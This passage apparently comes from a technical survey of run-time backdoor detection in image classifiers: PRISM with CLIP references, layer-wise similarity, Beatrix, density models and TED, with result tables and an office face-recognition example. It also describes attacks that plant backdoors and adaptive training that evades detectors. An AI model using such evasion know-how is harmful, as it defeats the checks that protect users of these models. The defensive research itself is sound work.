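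The blended pictures from the earlier table fooled PRISM slightly less often than they fooled the clean model. The ASR was 3.3% with 30% target-class content and 26.7% with 50%. An independent reference model cannot be expected to do much better, because it has to work from the same pictures.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. Without any updates from the input stream, the average ASR on traffic signs rose from 3.4% to 23.7%. Without prototypes, it rose to 8.5%, and the loss of clean accuracy grew from 5.6 to 13.6 points. Removing the skewness correction made little difference when the researchers chose the best ζ for each dataset. With the correction, ζ = −2 works on every dataset, so a defender with no triggered samples to test on doesn't have to search for a better value.

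### When the attacker has also tampered with the reference model

Li and colleagues argue that a backdoored model can still serve as the reference, as long as its backdoor differs from the one in the model being checked. The PRISM paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, using versions of CLIP that had their own backdoors.

| Backdoor in the reference model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
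| None | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| Different trigger | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different target class | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, same target class | 93.7% | 100% |

If the reference model has a backdoor with a different trigger, that backdoor stays inactive during the attack. A backdoor with the same trigger but another target class even helps the defender. For example, the suspect model may classify a triggered frog as an aeroplane while the trigger shifts the reference model toward "ship", which gives the aeroplane label even less support than usual. The defence fails only when both models associate the same trigger with the same class.

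Clean accuracy is almost identical in all four cases, so the defender could not use it to detect the last one. Xu and colleagues consider that case unrealistic because the attacker would need access to two unrelated supply chains, one of which produces a widely used public model. Their argument is convincing if the defender downloads the standard version of CLIP, but less so if the reference is a specialised model from a small developer or was trained on the same specialist dataset as the suspect model.

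An attacker may also be able to mislead a clean reference model. Text in an image can influence a vision-language model, and this made PRISM less effective but did not defeat it. An attacker could also use CLIP, which anyone can download, to compute adversarial noise that misleads the reference model on the same input that triggers the suspect model's backdoor. Keeping the choice of reference model private helps only partly, because some adversarial noise also works on models the attacker has never tested.

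### Why not replace the suspect model?

If the defender trusts the reference model and it is good enough to check every prediction, using it instead of the suspect model might seem simpler.

Replacing the classifier with CLIP would not work on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. When CLIP had to choose among the ten digits from their text descriptions alone, it was right for 13.4% of the images, while an ordinary classifier trained for the task reached 95.5%. Yet with CLIP as its reference model, PRISM reduced the ASR of three attacks to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

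CLIP can do this partly because its image features contain more information than its text descriptions can use. It may not connect the phrase "the digit seven" with a blurry seven on a wall, but it can still produce similar vectors for two blurry sevens. The suspect model supplies the missing labels, and it classifies most clean images correctly. The images that PRISM accepts as sevens are therefore mostly sevens, and the average of their vectors becomes a useful prototype. The check then resembles the original detector, except that it collects samples during use instead of beforehand.

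The threshold also helps because it depends on the usual margin for each class, not on whether the reference model makes the same prediction. If CLIP usually gives clean sevens a margin of 0.8, because it scores another digit slightly higher, the threshold may be 0.6. PRISM will then accept a seven with a margin of 0.75, even though CLIP alone would classify it as something else.

A more accurate reference model did not improve the results here. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that generates text, classified 64.5% of the house numbers correctly, but with it PRISM's ASR was between 3.6% and 8.0%, and clean accuracy fell by more than four points. Evidently, the quality of the features and how they are used in the score can matter more than the model's own classification accuracy.

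The same objection applies to the detector from Li and colleagues. A company with clean photographs of every employee could compare each new picture with all of them and choose the best match, but the chance of a mistake grows with the number of candidates. Suppose that, for a given photograph, each other employee has a 0.1% chance of scoring higher than the right one. A check against one wrong identity would rarely fail, but with 999 of them, at least one would score higher about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent. A good face-recognition network makes far fewer mistakes, so for faces the company might do well to replace the suspect model.

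Replacing the suspect model is also the better choice in several of PRISM's own tests, because CLIP alone was more accurate on 10 of the 17 datasets. On a collection of cat and dog breeds, CLIP classified 87.3% of the pictures correctly and the suspect model only 26.6%. PRISM raised the suspect model's accuracy by about two to five points, which still left it far below CLIP's. PRISM is useful mainly on the other seven datasets, which include house numbers, traffic signs and handwritten digits, because the suspect model is better than CLIP at those tasks.

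### Where public models lack coverage

A vision-language model is trained mostly on images and descriptions from the internet. Its training data probably doesn't include a company's employees, so a text anchor with an intern's name would contain almost no information about the intern's face. At the office door, PRISM would have to rely on prototypes, which take time to build. If the administrator uses the door twice a day, collecting 100 photographs takes 50 working days. A small set of verified photographs, as in the original detector, is more practical there.

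Unusual kinds of data create other gaps. Xu and colleagues name three-dimensional perception and industrial equipment monitoring as areas where public models may lack the knowledge for a reliable check. Medicine is particularly difficult because its specialised vision-language models often come from third parties that the user has no particular reason to trust.

The researchers tested a possible solution on images of tissue samples. They put the same backdoor in the suspect model and in QuiltNet, a vision-language model for tissue images. CLIP had no backdoor but classified only 53.7% of these images correctly. The researchers used CLIP to screen QuiltNet's predictions, then used the screened QuiltNet to check the suspect model. They call this a trust chain.

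| Reference model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| CLIP | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Backdoored QuiltNet | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Backdoored QuiltNet, screened by CLIP | 95.8% | 4.5% |

The chain stopped almost as many attacks as CLIP alone and kept most of QuiltNet's accuracy, but the error rate on clean images rose from 1.3% to 4.2%. A hospital would have to decide whether the risk of a backdoor justifies about three more wrong results per 100 clean images.

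## Comparing inside the suspect model, layer by layer

A defender who has no trustworthy reference model can use the suspect model itself. It already computes feature vectors for every input, so the defender only has to record them and compare them with those of clean samples from the predicted class. This requires access to the model's internal activations, which someone who rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

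The other drawback is that the argument from non-transferability no longer applies. The suspect model has learned the trigger, and the attacker may have trained the layers that produce the features. When the intern puts on the glasses, the features change through the layers until the model outputs "administrator". The detector can work only if the intern's features still differ measurably from the administrator's at some layer.

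### Latent separability

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) defines this assumption in terms of clusters. In the feature space of a backdoored model, triggered and clean samples with the target label form separate clusters, while the samples of any other class form a single cluster. The paper suggests this happens because, for the poisoned training images, the model tends to learn a separate shortcut rule that depends only on the trigger.

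Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, illustrate the idea with a linear classifier, which scores an input x for class t by the dot product of x with a weight vector wₜ. Several common training methods make this weight vector a weighted sum of training examples. If the training set of the target class includes a triggered example b, then

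wₜ = γ₁y₁ + … + γₙyₙ + αb,

where y₁ to yₙ are the clean examples of the class, no γ is negative, and α is positive. An input can get a high score by resembling the clean examples or by resembling b. Since b shows another class with a trigger added, part of it should point in a direction that no combination of clean examples can produce. That part is what separates a triggered input from a clean one with the same label.

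In a real network this can hold only approximately. A class may have thousands of clean training images while a layer has only a few hundred features, so the clean images can cover every direction. A triggered input then stands out only because its combination of features is unusual for the class, and how unusual depends on the attack, the network and the layer.

### The layer-wise method

Jebreel and colleagues built a detector that chooses the layer for the defender. It needs m clean samples of each class and no triggered ones. The preparation for each class goes as follows.

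1. In every layer l from the middle of the network to the end, the detector averages the feature vectors of the m clean samples. The average is the centroid c(l) of the class in that layer.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between each clean sample and the centroid in each of these layers, and averages the m results into one number per layer, s̄(l).
3. It finds the layer where this average rises most from the layer before, that is, where s̄(l) − s̄(l−1) is largest. This is the layer of interest (LOI).
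4. For every clean sample, it adds up the similarities in the LOI and the two layers before it. It then computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the m sums.

When an input x arrives and the model assigns it to the class, the detector computes the same sum,

S(x) = s(x, LOI − 2) + s(x, LOI − 1) + s(x, LOI),

where s(x, l) is the cosine similarity between the input's features and the centroid in layer l. It flags x if S(x) is below μ − 2.5σ.

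Suppose the face-recognition model has ten layers, and the similarities to the administrator's centroid are as follows.

| Layer | Administrator's clean photographs, average | Rise from the layer before | Intern with the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

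The largest rise is at layer 8, so the detector adds up layers 6, 7 and 8. The average sum for the clean photographs is 2.35. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the threshold is 2.35 − 2.5 · 0.08 = 2.15. The intern's sum is 1.79, so the detector raises an alarm. It would not have flagged the intern if it had used only layers 9 and 10.

The method adds little work at run time, because the model already computes all these features when it makes a prediction. The defender has to store only three centroids and a threshold for each class.

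The published pseudocode extracts features only from the middle layer onwards. If the largest rise comes directly after the middle, the sum also needs the layer just before the middle, so the defender should extract that one too. The threshold is also slightly too strict, especially when m is small, because each clean sample helps to form the centroid and is therefore a little closer to it than a new image of the same class would be. Leaving each sample out of the centroid while measuring its own similarity would avoid this problem.

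### Why the last layers can be the wrong place

Earlier detectors mostly used the last feature layer, the network's penultimate layer. This is sensible in a reference model that has never seen the trigger, but risky in the suspect model. Training pushes images with the same label together towards the end of the network, and the poisoned training images have the target label. Triggered inputs may therefore lie among clean images of the target class by the last feature layer.

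The early layers are not much use either, because edges and colours are poor indicators of the class. Jebreel and colleagues found useful layers in between, in the second half of the network. In these layers, clean images start to approach the centroid of their class, while triggered images are still far away because the trigger has not yet taken effect. A layer or two later, the triggered images get close too.

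Their single-layer tests on CIFAR-10 show how narrow this zone can be. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) for the later layers of a ten-layer network. The false positive rate (FPR) was about 2% or lower in every case.

| Layer | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Sum of three layers | 91.0% | 99.1% |

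Layer 10 outputs the class scores, so it cannot distinguish two groups of images with the same label. For WaNet, the last feature layer (layer 9) already misses 40% of triggered inputs. The sum of layers 7, 8 and 9 does worse than layer 8 alone because the other two layers dilute the difference. But a defender without triggered samples cannot know that layer 8 is best, and using the sum protects against choosing a worse layer.

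On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, a detector that used only the last feature layer flagged only 1.3% of the signs with BadNets triggers, compared with 4.9% of the clean signs. With the three selected layers, it flagged 99.99% of the triggered signs. Two other detectors also caught far more triggered signs when they used features from those layers.

Choosing a layer from clean samples alone relies on the difference being largest where the clean images of a class cluster together. This pattern has been observed, but it has exceptions. With WaNet on the traffic signs, the largest difference was outside the three selected layers, though the difference within them was still large enough for the detector to catch every triggered sign.

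### Results against six attacks

Jebreel and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 for GTSRB. They ran the detector five times against each attack, with a tenth of the test images as the clean set. Poisoned images made up 10% of the training data for WaNet and IAD and 5% for the other attacks.

| Attack | TPR on CIFAR-10 | FPR on CIFAR-10 | TPR on GTSRB | FPR on GTSRB |
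|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.38% | 1.35% | 99.99% | 6.23% |
| Blended | 100% | 1.59% | 100% | 6.72% |
| Clean-label, with the BadNets patch | 100% | 1.20% | 100% | 5.95% |
| WaNet | 91.04% | 1.48% | 100% | 6.49% |
| ISSBA | 98.97% | 1.17% | 100% | 5.43% |
| IAD | 99.12% | 1.26% | 100% | 4.67% |
| Average | 98.09% | 1.34% | 100% | 5.92% |

These detection rates are very good, and the tests cover a wider range of triggers than the 2021 tests of NTD, the detector with a reference model, which used only two patches. The main weakness is the FPR on traffic signs, where the detector would reject about one clean sign in 17. If the sums followed a normal distribution, only 0.6% of clean inputs would fall more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

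The small number of clean samples may explain part of the excess. The defender had 100 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only about 29 per sign on GTSRB, so each GTSRB image had more influence on its class centroid. The cosine similarities probably also have a longer lower tail than a normal distribution, since they cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below it.

In several cases the TPR is higher than the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. For WaNet on GTSRB, the ASR was 91.8% but the TPR was 100%. The detector should mostly classify inputs whose triggers failed as normal, so the reported TPRs probably count only successful attacks, although the paper defines the TPR over all triggered inputs.

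On CIFAR-10, the model with the BadNets backdoor misclassified 8.6% of clean images, but the detector's FPR was only 1.35%. Unlike detectors that use a reference model, it therefore seems to have let most ordinary mistakes pass. If the suspect model mistakes a cat for a dog, it has probably found dog-like features, so its own features will agree with its prediction. This keeps false alarms low when the model is not very accurate, but the detector hardly checks whether an answer is right, only whether the model reached it in the usual way.

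### The threshold, the distance and the poisoning rate

The researchers varied the threshold for IAD on CIFAR-10, and also replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors.

| Standard deviations from the mean | TPR, cosine | FPR, cosine | TPR, Euclidean | FPR, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 18.7% | 97.1% | 13.6% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 8.7% | 95.7% | 8.7% |
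| 2 | 99.8% | 3.9% | 70.8% | 4.7% |
| 2.5 | 99.1% | 1.3% | 53.1% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

With cosine similarity, the defender can raise the threshold from 2 to 3 standard deviations, cut false alarms by about 90% and still catch 96% of triggered inputs. With Euclidean distance, the same change makes the defender miss most of them. The researchers suggest that the direction of the feature vectors matters more for detection than their length. Euclidean distance depends on both, so ordinary variation in length can hide a difference in direction. This comparison covers only one attack, and a different distance might suit another attack better.

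The amount of poison made little difference to detection. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 10% increased the ASR from 94.2% to 97.6%, while the TPR stayed between 99.3% and 99.8% and the FPR between 1.3% and 1.6%. However, even 1% is 500 images, and some attacks need far fewer.

### An attacker who knows the method

Jebreel and colleagues also tested their detector against backdoored models designed to evade it. They trained these models to be accurate and to keep the features of triggered images close in direction to those of the target class. The detector still caught 94% of triggered inputs when the model's clean accuracy was about 90%, close to its normal level. When they put slightly more weight on feature similarity, the detector caught only 24%, but clean accuracy also fell to 80%.

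They argue that a user would reject a model this inaccurate. That is convincing for CIFAR-10, where the expected accuracy is well known. A company that orders a model for a new task has no such standard and might accept 80% as the best available. The test also covers one trigger, one dataset and one way of evading the detector, so it gives only a limited idea of what a determined attacker could do.

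### How far triggered inputs lie from the target class

Later studies measured the gap between triggered and clean features directly, mostly to understand backdoors or to find backdoored models. Their results are relevant to the same assumption and cover attacks and networks that Jebreel and colleagues did not test.

Yang and colleagues used a few clean samples to learn which features of a layer the model needs to recognise the target class. They then used those features to compute images' average cosine similarity to clean target-class images, counting negative values as zero. The figures below are for the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 models.

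| Attack | Other classes, no trigger | Other classes, with trigger | Target class, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| One changed pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| IAD | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
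| Bpp, which reduces the number of colours | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

For the first six attacks, adding the trigger did not make the images more similar to the target class in these features. The model changed its prediction for some other reason, as latent separability requires. The IAD and Bpp triggers, however, more than doubled the similarity and closed most of the gap, so the features of those images contain part of what the model recognises as the target class. The layer-wise detector still caught 99% of IAD inputs on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it compares all the features of three layers, including those that respond to the trigger.

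These results hold for weak poisoning too. Yang and colleagues used roughly the smallest poisoning rate that gave an ASR of about 90%, which for BadNets was 0.1% of the training data, or 50 images. But the table contains averages, which do not show how many individual images overlap. A gap of 0.10, as with Bpp, could be easy or hard to detect, depending on how much clean images of the class vary.

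The gap was widest in the last convolutional layer for seven of the eight attacks, so that layer is often a good place to look, at least on CIFAR-10. It failed on traffic signs, so a defender cannot always rely on it.

Yang and colleagues also tested a trigger made from pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target class. As they made the trigger more visible, the triggered images' similarity to the class rose from 0.40 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 for clean pictures of dogs. In such a case, these features barely separate triggered images from clean ones, because the trigger is itself an example of the target class.

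### A consistent direction is not always a large distance

Two studies from 2026 found that a trigger often shifts the features of every image in much the same direction. Both studies used pairs of images identical except for the trigger, subtracted the clean features from the triggered ones, and averaged the differences.

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did this for vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them in parallel. They then changed the weights of 33 backdoored models so that the layers could no longer write anything in the average direction. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The trigger must therefore have occupied a direction that contributed little to classifying ordinary images. The main exception was the blended attack on CIFAR-100,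 which still worked after the change.

The layer where the trigger took effect depended on the attack. A transformer collects information about the whole image in one additional vector, from which it makes its prediction. Subtle triggers spread over the image, such as WaNet's and ISSBA's, reached this vector in earlier layers than fixed patches did. For each attack, the pattern was similar across datasets and poisoning rates. Jebreel and colleagues choose a layer using only clean samples, so their choice cannot adapt to the kind of trigger. Adding up three layers was enough to cover the variation in their convolutional networks, but they did not test transformers.

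Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, used the average direction to repair triggered images in convolutional networks. They subtracted it from the features at one of five points in the network and let the remaining layers make a new prediction. In ten of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network they tried, subtracting at the best point brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of the accuracy on clean ones. In the worst case, IAD on traffic signs, the difference was 13 points.

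Here too the best layer depended on the attack. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, subtracting the direction at the first point restored the correct label for 93% of blended images but only 3% of IAD images. Subtracting it at the last point restored the label for 51% of blended images and 88% of IAD images. Ahlers and colleagues note that early layers were often best for repair, in contrast to the advice to look in the second half of the network.

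The two findings are compatible because a shift too small to detect in a single image can still be measured across many images and removed. Suppose clean images vary by about 10 units along some direction in an early layer, and a trigger moves every image 3 units along it. Averaging the differences between 100 pairs of clean and triggered copies reveals the shift, and subtracting it restores the image. But a detector that sees a single triggered image has no clean copy to subtract, so it can't distinguish a 3-unit shift from ordinary variation. Comparison with clean samples works better in later layers, where images of the same class lie closer together and images of other classes stand out.

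Both studies calculated these directions with full knowledge of the trigger. Their results are good evidence that a trigger leaves a consistent trace inside the model, but a defender who has only clean samples cannot find the trace this way.

### Stealth in the image and stealth in the features

The broadest measurements come from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten attacks on four datasets. It measures how much each trigger changes the image, how far the trigger separates triggered from clean features in the penultimate layer, and how concentrated the backdoor is in particular parts of the network.

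Attacks that were harder to see were not harder to detect from their features. There was almost no correlation (about −0.1 on average) between the measures of visible change and those of feature separation. Bpp changed the images least of the ten attacks, but its features were more clearly separated than those of most of the others.

Some attacks try to make the features of triggered inputs resemble those of clean inputs, and they can shrink the gap considerably while the backdoor still works. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoned data, BadNets had a separation of 1.27, where zero means that triggered and clean features have the same distribution. An attack designed to reduce this separation had a value of 0.69 and still had an attack success rate of 90.6%.

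Other low values are less worrying. On Imagenette, a small image dataset of everyday objects, one version of Bpp had a separation of only 0.04, but its ASR was 1%. There was nothing to separate because the model had never learned the backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues therefore recommend reading separation values together with the ASR.

The measured separation also depends on which images are used. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, had an ASR of 98.9% on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poisoned data. Its silhouette score was about zero, meaning that its poisoned and clean samples were completely mixed by this measure. But the study computed the score from poisoned training images, which in a clean-label attack belong to the target class. The other measure used triggered test images, like those a detector receives at run time, and gave 1.90, close to the 2.01 for BadNets with 5% poisoned data.

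All these values come from the penultimate layer, where triggered inputs have had the most layers in which to approach the target class. An earlier layer might separate the stealthier attacks better, but the study did not measure this.

A defender cannot repeat such measurements on a suspect model, because they require triggered images. Clean pictures of other classes can substitute for triggered images when the features come from an independent reference model, but not when they come from the suspect model, because its features for a clean picture of the intern are a poor guide to its features once the intern puts on the glasses. The defender can use the clean set to set the threshold and estimate the FPR, but cannot know what share of triggered inputs will get through until someone presents the trigger.

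## Other ways to measure distance from clean features

A similarity score turns hundreds of features into one number, so inputs that differ in important ways can get the same score. Cosine similarity to a class centroid, for example, ignores which features normally rise and fall together, as well as the input's features in earlier layers. Several detectors use this information. They all take their features from the suspect model, so they still can't detect triggered inputs unless those inputs differ from clean ones somewhere inside it, but the difference no longer has to appear as a low similarity score.

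### Products of features

Suppose a layer has only two features, which respond to light on the left and right sides of a face. In the administrator's clean photographs, the light always comes from one side or the other, so half have features (1, 3) and half have (3, 1). Of the intern's photographs with the trigger, half have features (1, 1) and half have (3, 3). Both groups average (2, 2).

| Photograph | Features | Cosine similarity to (2, 2) | Product of the features |
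|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator, light from the right | (1, 3) | 0.89 | 3 |
| Administrator, light from the left | (3, 1) | 0.89 | 3 |
| Intern with the trigger, dim light | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Intern with the trigger, bright light | (3, 3) | 1.00 | 9 |

A comparison with the centroid would give the intern higher scores than the administrator. The products, however, separate the two groups completely. In general, the average product of two features x and y is

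E[xy] = E[x] · E[y] + cov(x, y),

where the covariance cov(x, y) is positive if the features tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. Here the average product is 2 · 2 − 1 = 3 for the administrator and 2 · 2 + 1 = 5 for the intern, so the products differ although the averages agree.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equation for whole feature vectors to justify its detector, Beatrix. The equation describes averages over many inputs, but a detector has to classify one input at a time. If the intern's photograph happened to produce (1, 3), the product would not reveal it either.

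Beatrix works on the channels of a convolutional layer. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces, and it records where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. For channels i and j, Beatrix multiplies the two activations at each position k and adds up the results:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ vᵢₖ · vⱼₖ.

The table of these sums for all pairs of channels is the Gram matrix. An entry is large if two patterns often occur in the same places. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions of the matrix. For order p, it raises every activation to the power p before multiplying, then takes the p-th root of the sum. This gives strong activations more weight. For example, if the products at four positions are 1, 1, 1 and 1 in one image and 4, 0, 0 and 0 in another, the first-order entry is 4 for both, but the second-order entry is 2 for the first image and 4 for the second.

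From the clean samples of each class, Beatrix computes the median of every entry and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a sample from that median. The normal range of an entry extends from 10 MADs below the median to 10 MADs above it. An input's entry s contributes nothing to the score if it lies within the range. Otherwise it contributes

(min − s) / min if s is below the range, or (s − max) / max if s is above it.

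Beatrix averages the contributions of all entries to get the input's score, and flags the input if its score is higher than, say, 95% of clean samples' scores. In the example, if the administrator's products had a median of 3 and a MAD of 0.1, the normal range would be 2 to 4. The intern's products of 1 and 9 would then contribute 0.5 and 1.25.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different entries for each order, far too many for a defender with a few dozen samples to model jointly. Beatrix therefore treats each entry separately and relies on the products to capture how the channels are related. It also uses medians, which are less sensitive to a few bad samples than averages are.

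### How well Beatrix works

Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). In the first five rows, the FPR is calculated from the reported precision (the share of flagged images that contained a trigger), given that half of the test images contained one.

| Trigger | Dataset | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAD | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 4.8% |
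| IAD | GTSRB | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Fixed patterns | CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 2.9% |
| Fixed patterns | GTSRB | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| ISSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | 98.5% | 1.0% |
| Reflections, as in a window | GTSRB | 98.5% | 1% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 5% |
| Two ordinary objects in one picture | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 5% |

Sample-specific triggers (IAD and ISSBA) were no harder for Beatrix to detect than fixed ones. SCAn, an earlier detector that looks for a difference between averages, caught only 28.6% of the IAD inputs on CIFAR-10, though it caught 83.3% on traffic signs. This fits the argument that averages alone can miss a trigger, but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

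Once the features are available, the calculation takes about 35 microseconds per image using four orders. Ma and colleagues found no further benefit from higher orders.

Beatrix can also test, for each class, whether the flagged and unflagged inputs it has collected come from the same distribution, which helps identify the target class. On 43 traffic-sign models with IAD backdoors, one for each possible target class, this test found 41 of the 43 target classes and wrongly identified six others. It still identified the target class with only eight clean images per class, or when five of the 30 images were poisoned. These two results are only for identifying the target class, so they do not show that Beatrix can screen single inputs equally well with so few samples.

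An attacker who controls training can penalise the model whenever the feature products of triggered images differ from those of the target class. With a moderate penalty on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.8%, about four points below normal, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 94.6%. Beatrix caught 83.3% of triggered inputs at an FPR of 5% and 51.7% at an FPR of 1%. Doubling the penalty reduced detection to 40.5% and 14.0%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 69.5%. Ma and colleagues stress that loss of accuracy, but the moderate penalty is more worrying in practice because a customer might well accept a model that is 90% accurate. On traffic signs, the moderate penalty had little effect, and Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered inputs at an FPR of 1%.

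### A density model for every class

Beatrix measures only how unusual an input is for its predicted class. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* describes a detector that also estimates the true class of a triggered input. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2022) call it an in-flight detector because it catches attackers as they use the trigger.

The method can be used only after another defence has established that the model has a backdoor, identified the target class and reconstructed an approximate trigger. The reconstruction often looks quite different from the real trigger, so searching for it in an input's pixels is unreliable. But both patterns should activate much the same neurons near the end of the network, and the detector relies on this in the following steps.

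1. It adds the reconstructed trigger to the clean images of every class except the target class. It leaves the clean images of the target class as they are.
2. It runs all these images through the suspect model and records their penultimate-layer features.
3. For each class, it fits a density model to the features. This is a mixture of several normal distributions, and it gives any feature vector a likelihood, which is high where the class has many samples.
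4. When the suspect model assigns a new input to the target class, the detector computes the likelihood of the input's features under each class's model.
5. If the target class has the highest likelihood, the detector accepts the prediction. Otherwise it flags the input and names the class with the highest likelihood as the source class.

In the office, the reference groups would be "the administrator without the glasses", "the intern with something like the glasses" and so on for every other employee. The company would then learn from the detector that someone had tried to pass as the administrator, and who it probably was. The detector needs no threshold because it only compares likelihoods. This is convenient, but without a threshold the defender has no direct way to trade false alarms against missed attacks.

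The main tests used CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class and three triggers: a faint chessboard pattern, a single bright pixel and a white square. For each trigger, one attack poisoned images from a single source class and another poisoned images from all nine non-target classes. The TPR ranged from 94.5% to almost 100%, and the detector raised no false alarms. With only about 900 clean test images of the target class, the true FPR could still be as high as about 0.3%. The detector identified the correct source class for 63% to 89% of triggered inputs, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine classes.

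The FPR was also low on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, at 0.2% to 1.3%. On PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, it was 14.3% with five clean images per person. But only 15 test pictures of the target person remained, so this rate must come from one false alarm in seven pictures or two in 14. The test is too small to estimate how often the detector would stop legitimate users in practice. The detector caught at least 98.6% of the triggered faces and identified the right person for 55% or 72% of them, depending on the trigger.

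The attacks that poisoned only one source class do not fully test source-specific backdoors. An attacker who wants the trigger to fail for other classes normally also trains the model on correctly labelled images from those classes that contain the trigger, and these attacks omitted that step.

Sample-specific triggers are a more basic problem, because there is no single pattern to reconstruct. Ma and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, one of the two reconstruction methods that Li, Xiang and colleagues used, on models with IAD backdoors. It found the target class in only eight of 43 traffic-sign models. For the other 35, the in-flight detector would have lacked the target class it needs to select which predictions to check.

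### Ranks among clean neighbours

The detectors so far look at the features in one layer or add up similarities over a few. An attacker can try to make triggered inputs resemble the target class in those layers, but the inputs' features still have to change from resembling one class to resembling another as they pass through the network. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tracks this change with a detector called TED.

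The defender stores the features that m clean samples from each class produce in many layers, by default all the convolutional ones. For each input, TED ranks all the stored samples in each layer by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest sample from the predicted class. The result is a sequence of ranks K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ, one per layer.

Suppose the company stores 200 photographs, 20 of each of ten employees. For a clean photograph of the administrator, the nearest stored photograph of the administrator might rank 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in six successive layers. For the intern with the glasses, the ranks might be 48, 61, 35, 12, 1 and 1. In the early layers, many photographs of other people are closer to the intern's than any of the administrator's. A photograph of the administrator is the closest only in the last two layers, once the trigger has taken effect.

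TED uses ranks because distances in different layers are not comparable. One layer may have thousands of features and another a few hundred, but a rank of 5 out of 200 means the same thing in both.

To judge an input by its sequence, TED computes the same ranks for the stored samples, leaving each sample out of its own comparison. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation among these clean sequences. TED treats an input as an outlier if its sequence fits those patterns badly. The defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean samples to treat as outliers.

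The PCA model doesn't depend much on particular classes. Trained on ten ImageNet classes and tested on ten others, TED still had a TPR of 93.5% and an FPR of 3.5%. The number of layers matters more. On a four-layer network with a trigger composed of ordinary objects, TED's AUC was 74% when it used the convolutional layers alone and 98% when it used every layer.

### An attack that is both source-specific and sample-specific

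Mo and colleagues also built a demanding test attack called SSDT. The attacker trains the classifier together with a second network that generates a different trigger for every image. Each trigger works only on the image it was made for, and only if that image belongs to the source class. The attack success rate was between 98.4% and 99.5% on three datasets.

Each detector had 1,000 clean images in total, and the researchers set every threshold to flag about 5% of images without triggers. The table shows the share of images that TED and Beatrix flagged.

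| Dataset | Detector | Source class, with trigger | Other classes, with trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TED | 100% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Beatrix | 82.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TED | 100% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Beatrix | 90.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| GTSRB | TED | 100% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| GTSRB | Beatrix | 100% | 62.6% | 4.1% |

TED caught every attack, while Beatrix missed some on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Beatrix also flagged roughly half of the images from other classes that carried a trigger. Mo and colleagues count these as false positives because the model classifies such images correctly. But an honest user would hardly ever present a trigger that a network computed for one particular image, so an alarm could be useful evidence of an attempted attack. The high false positive rates would matter more for an everyday trigger such as glasses,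 because Beatrix might stop many employees who wear them.

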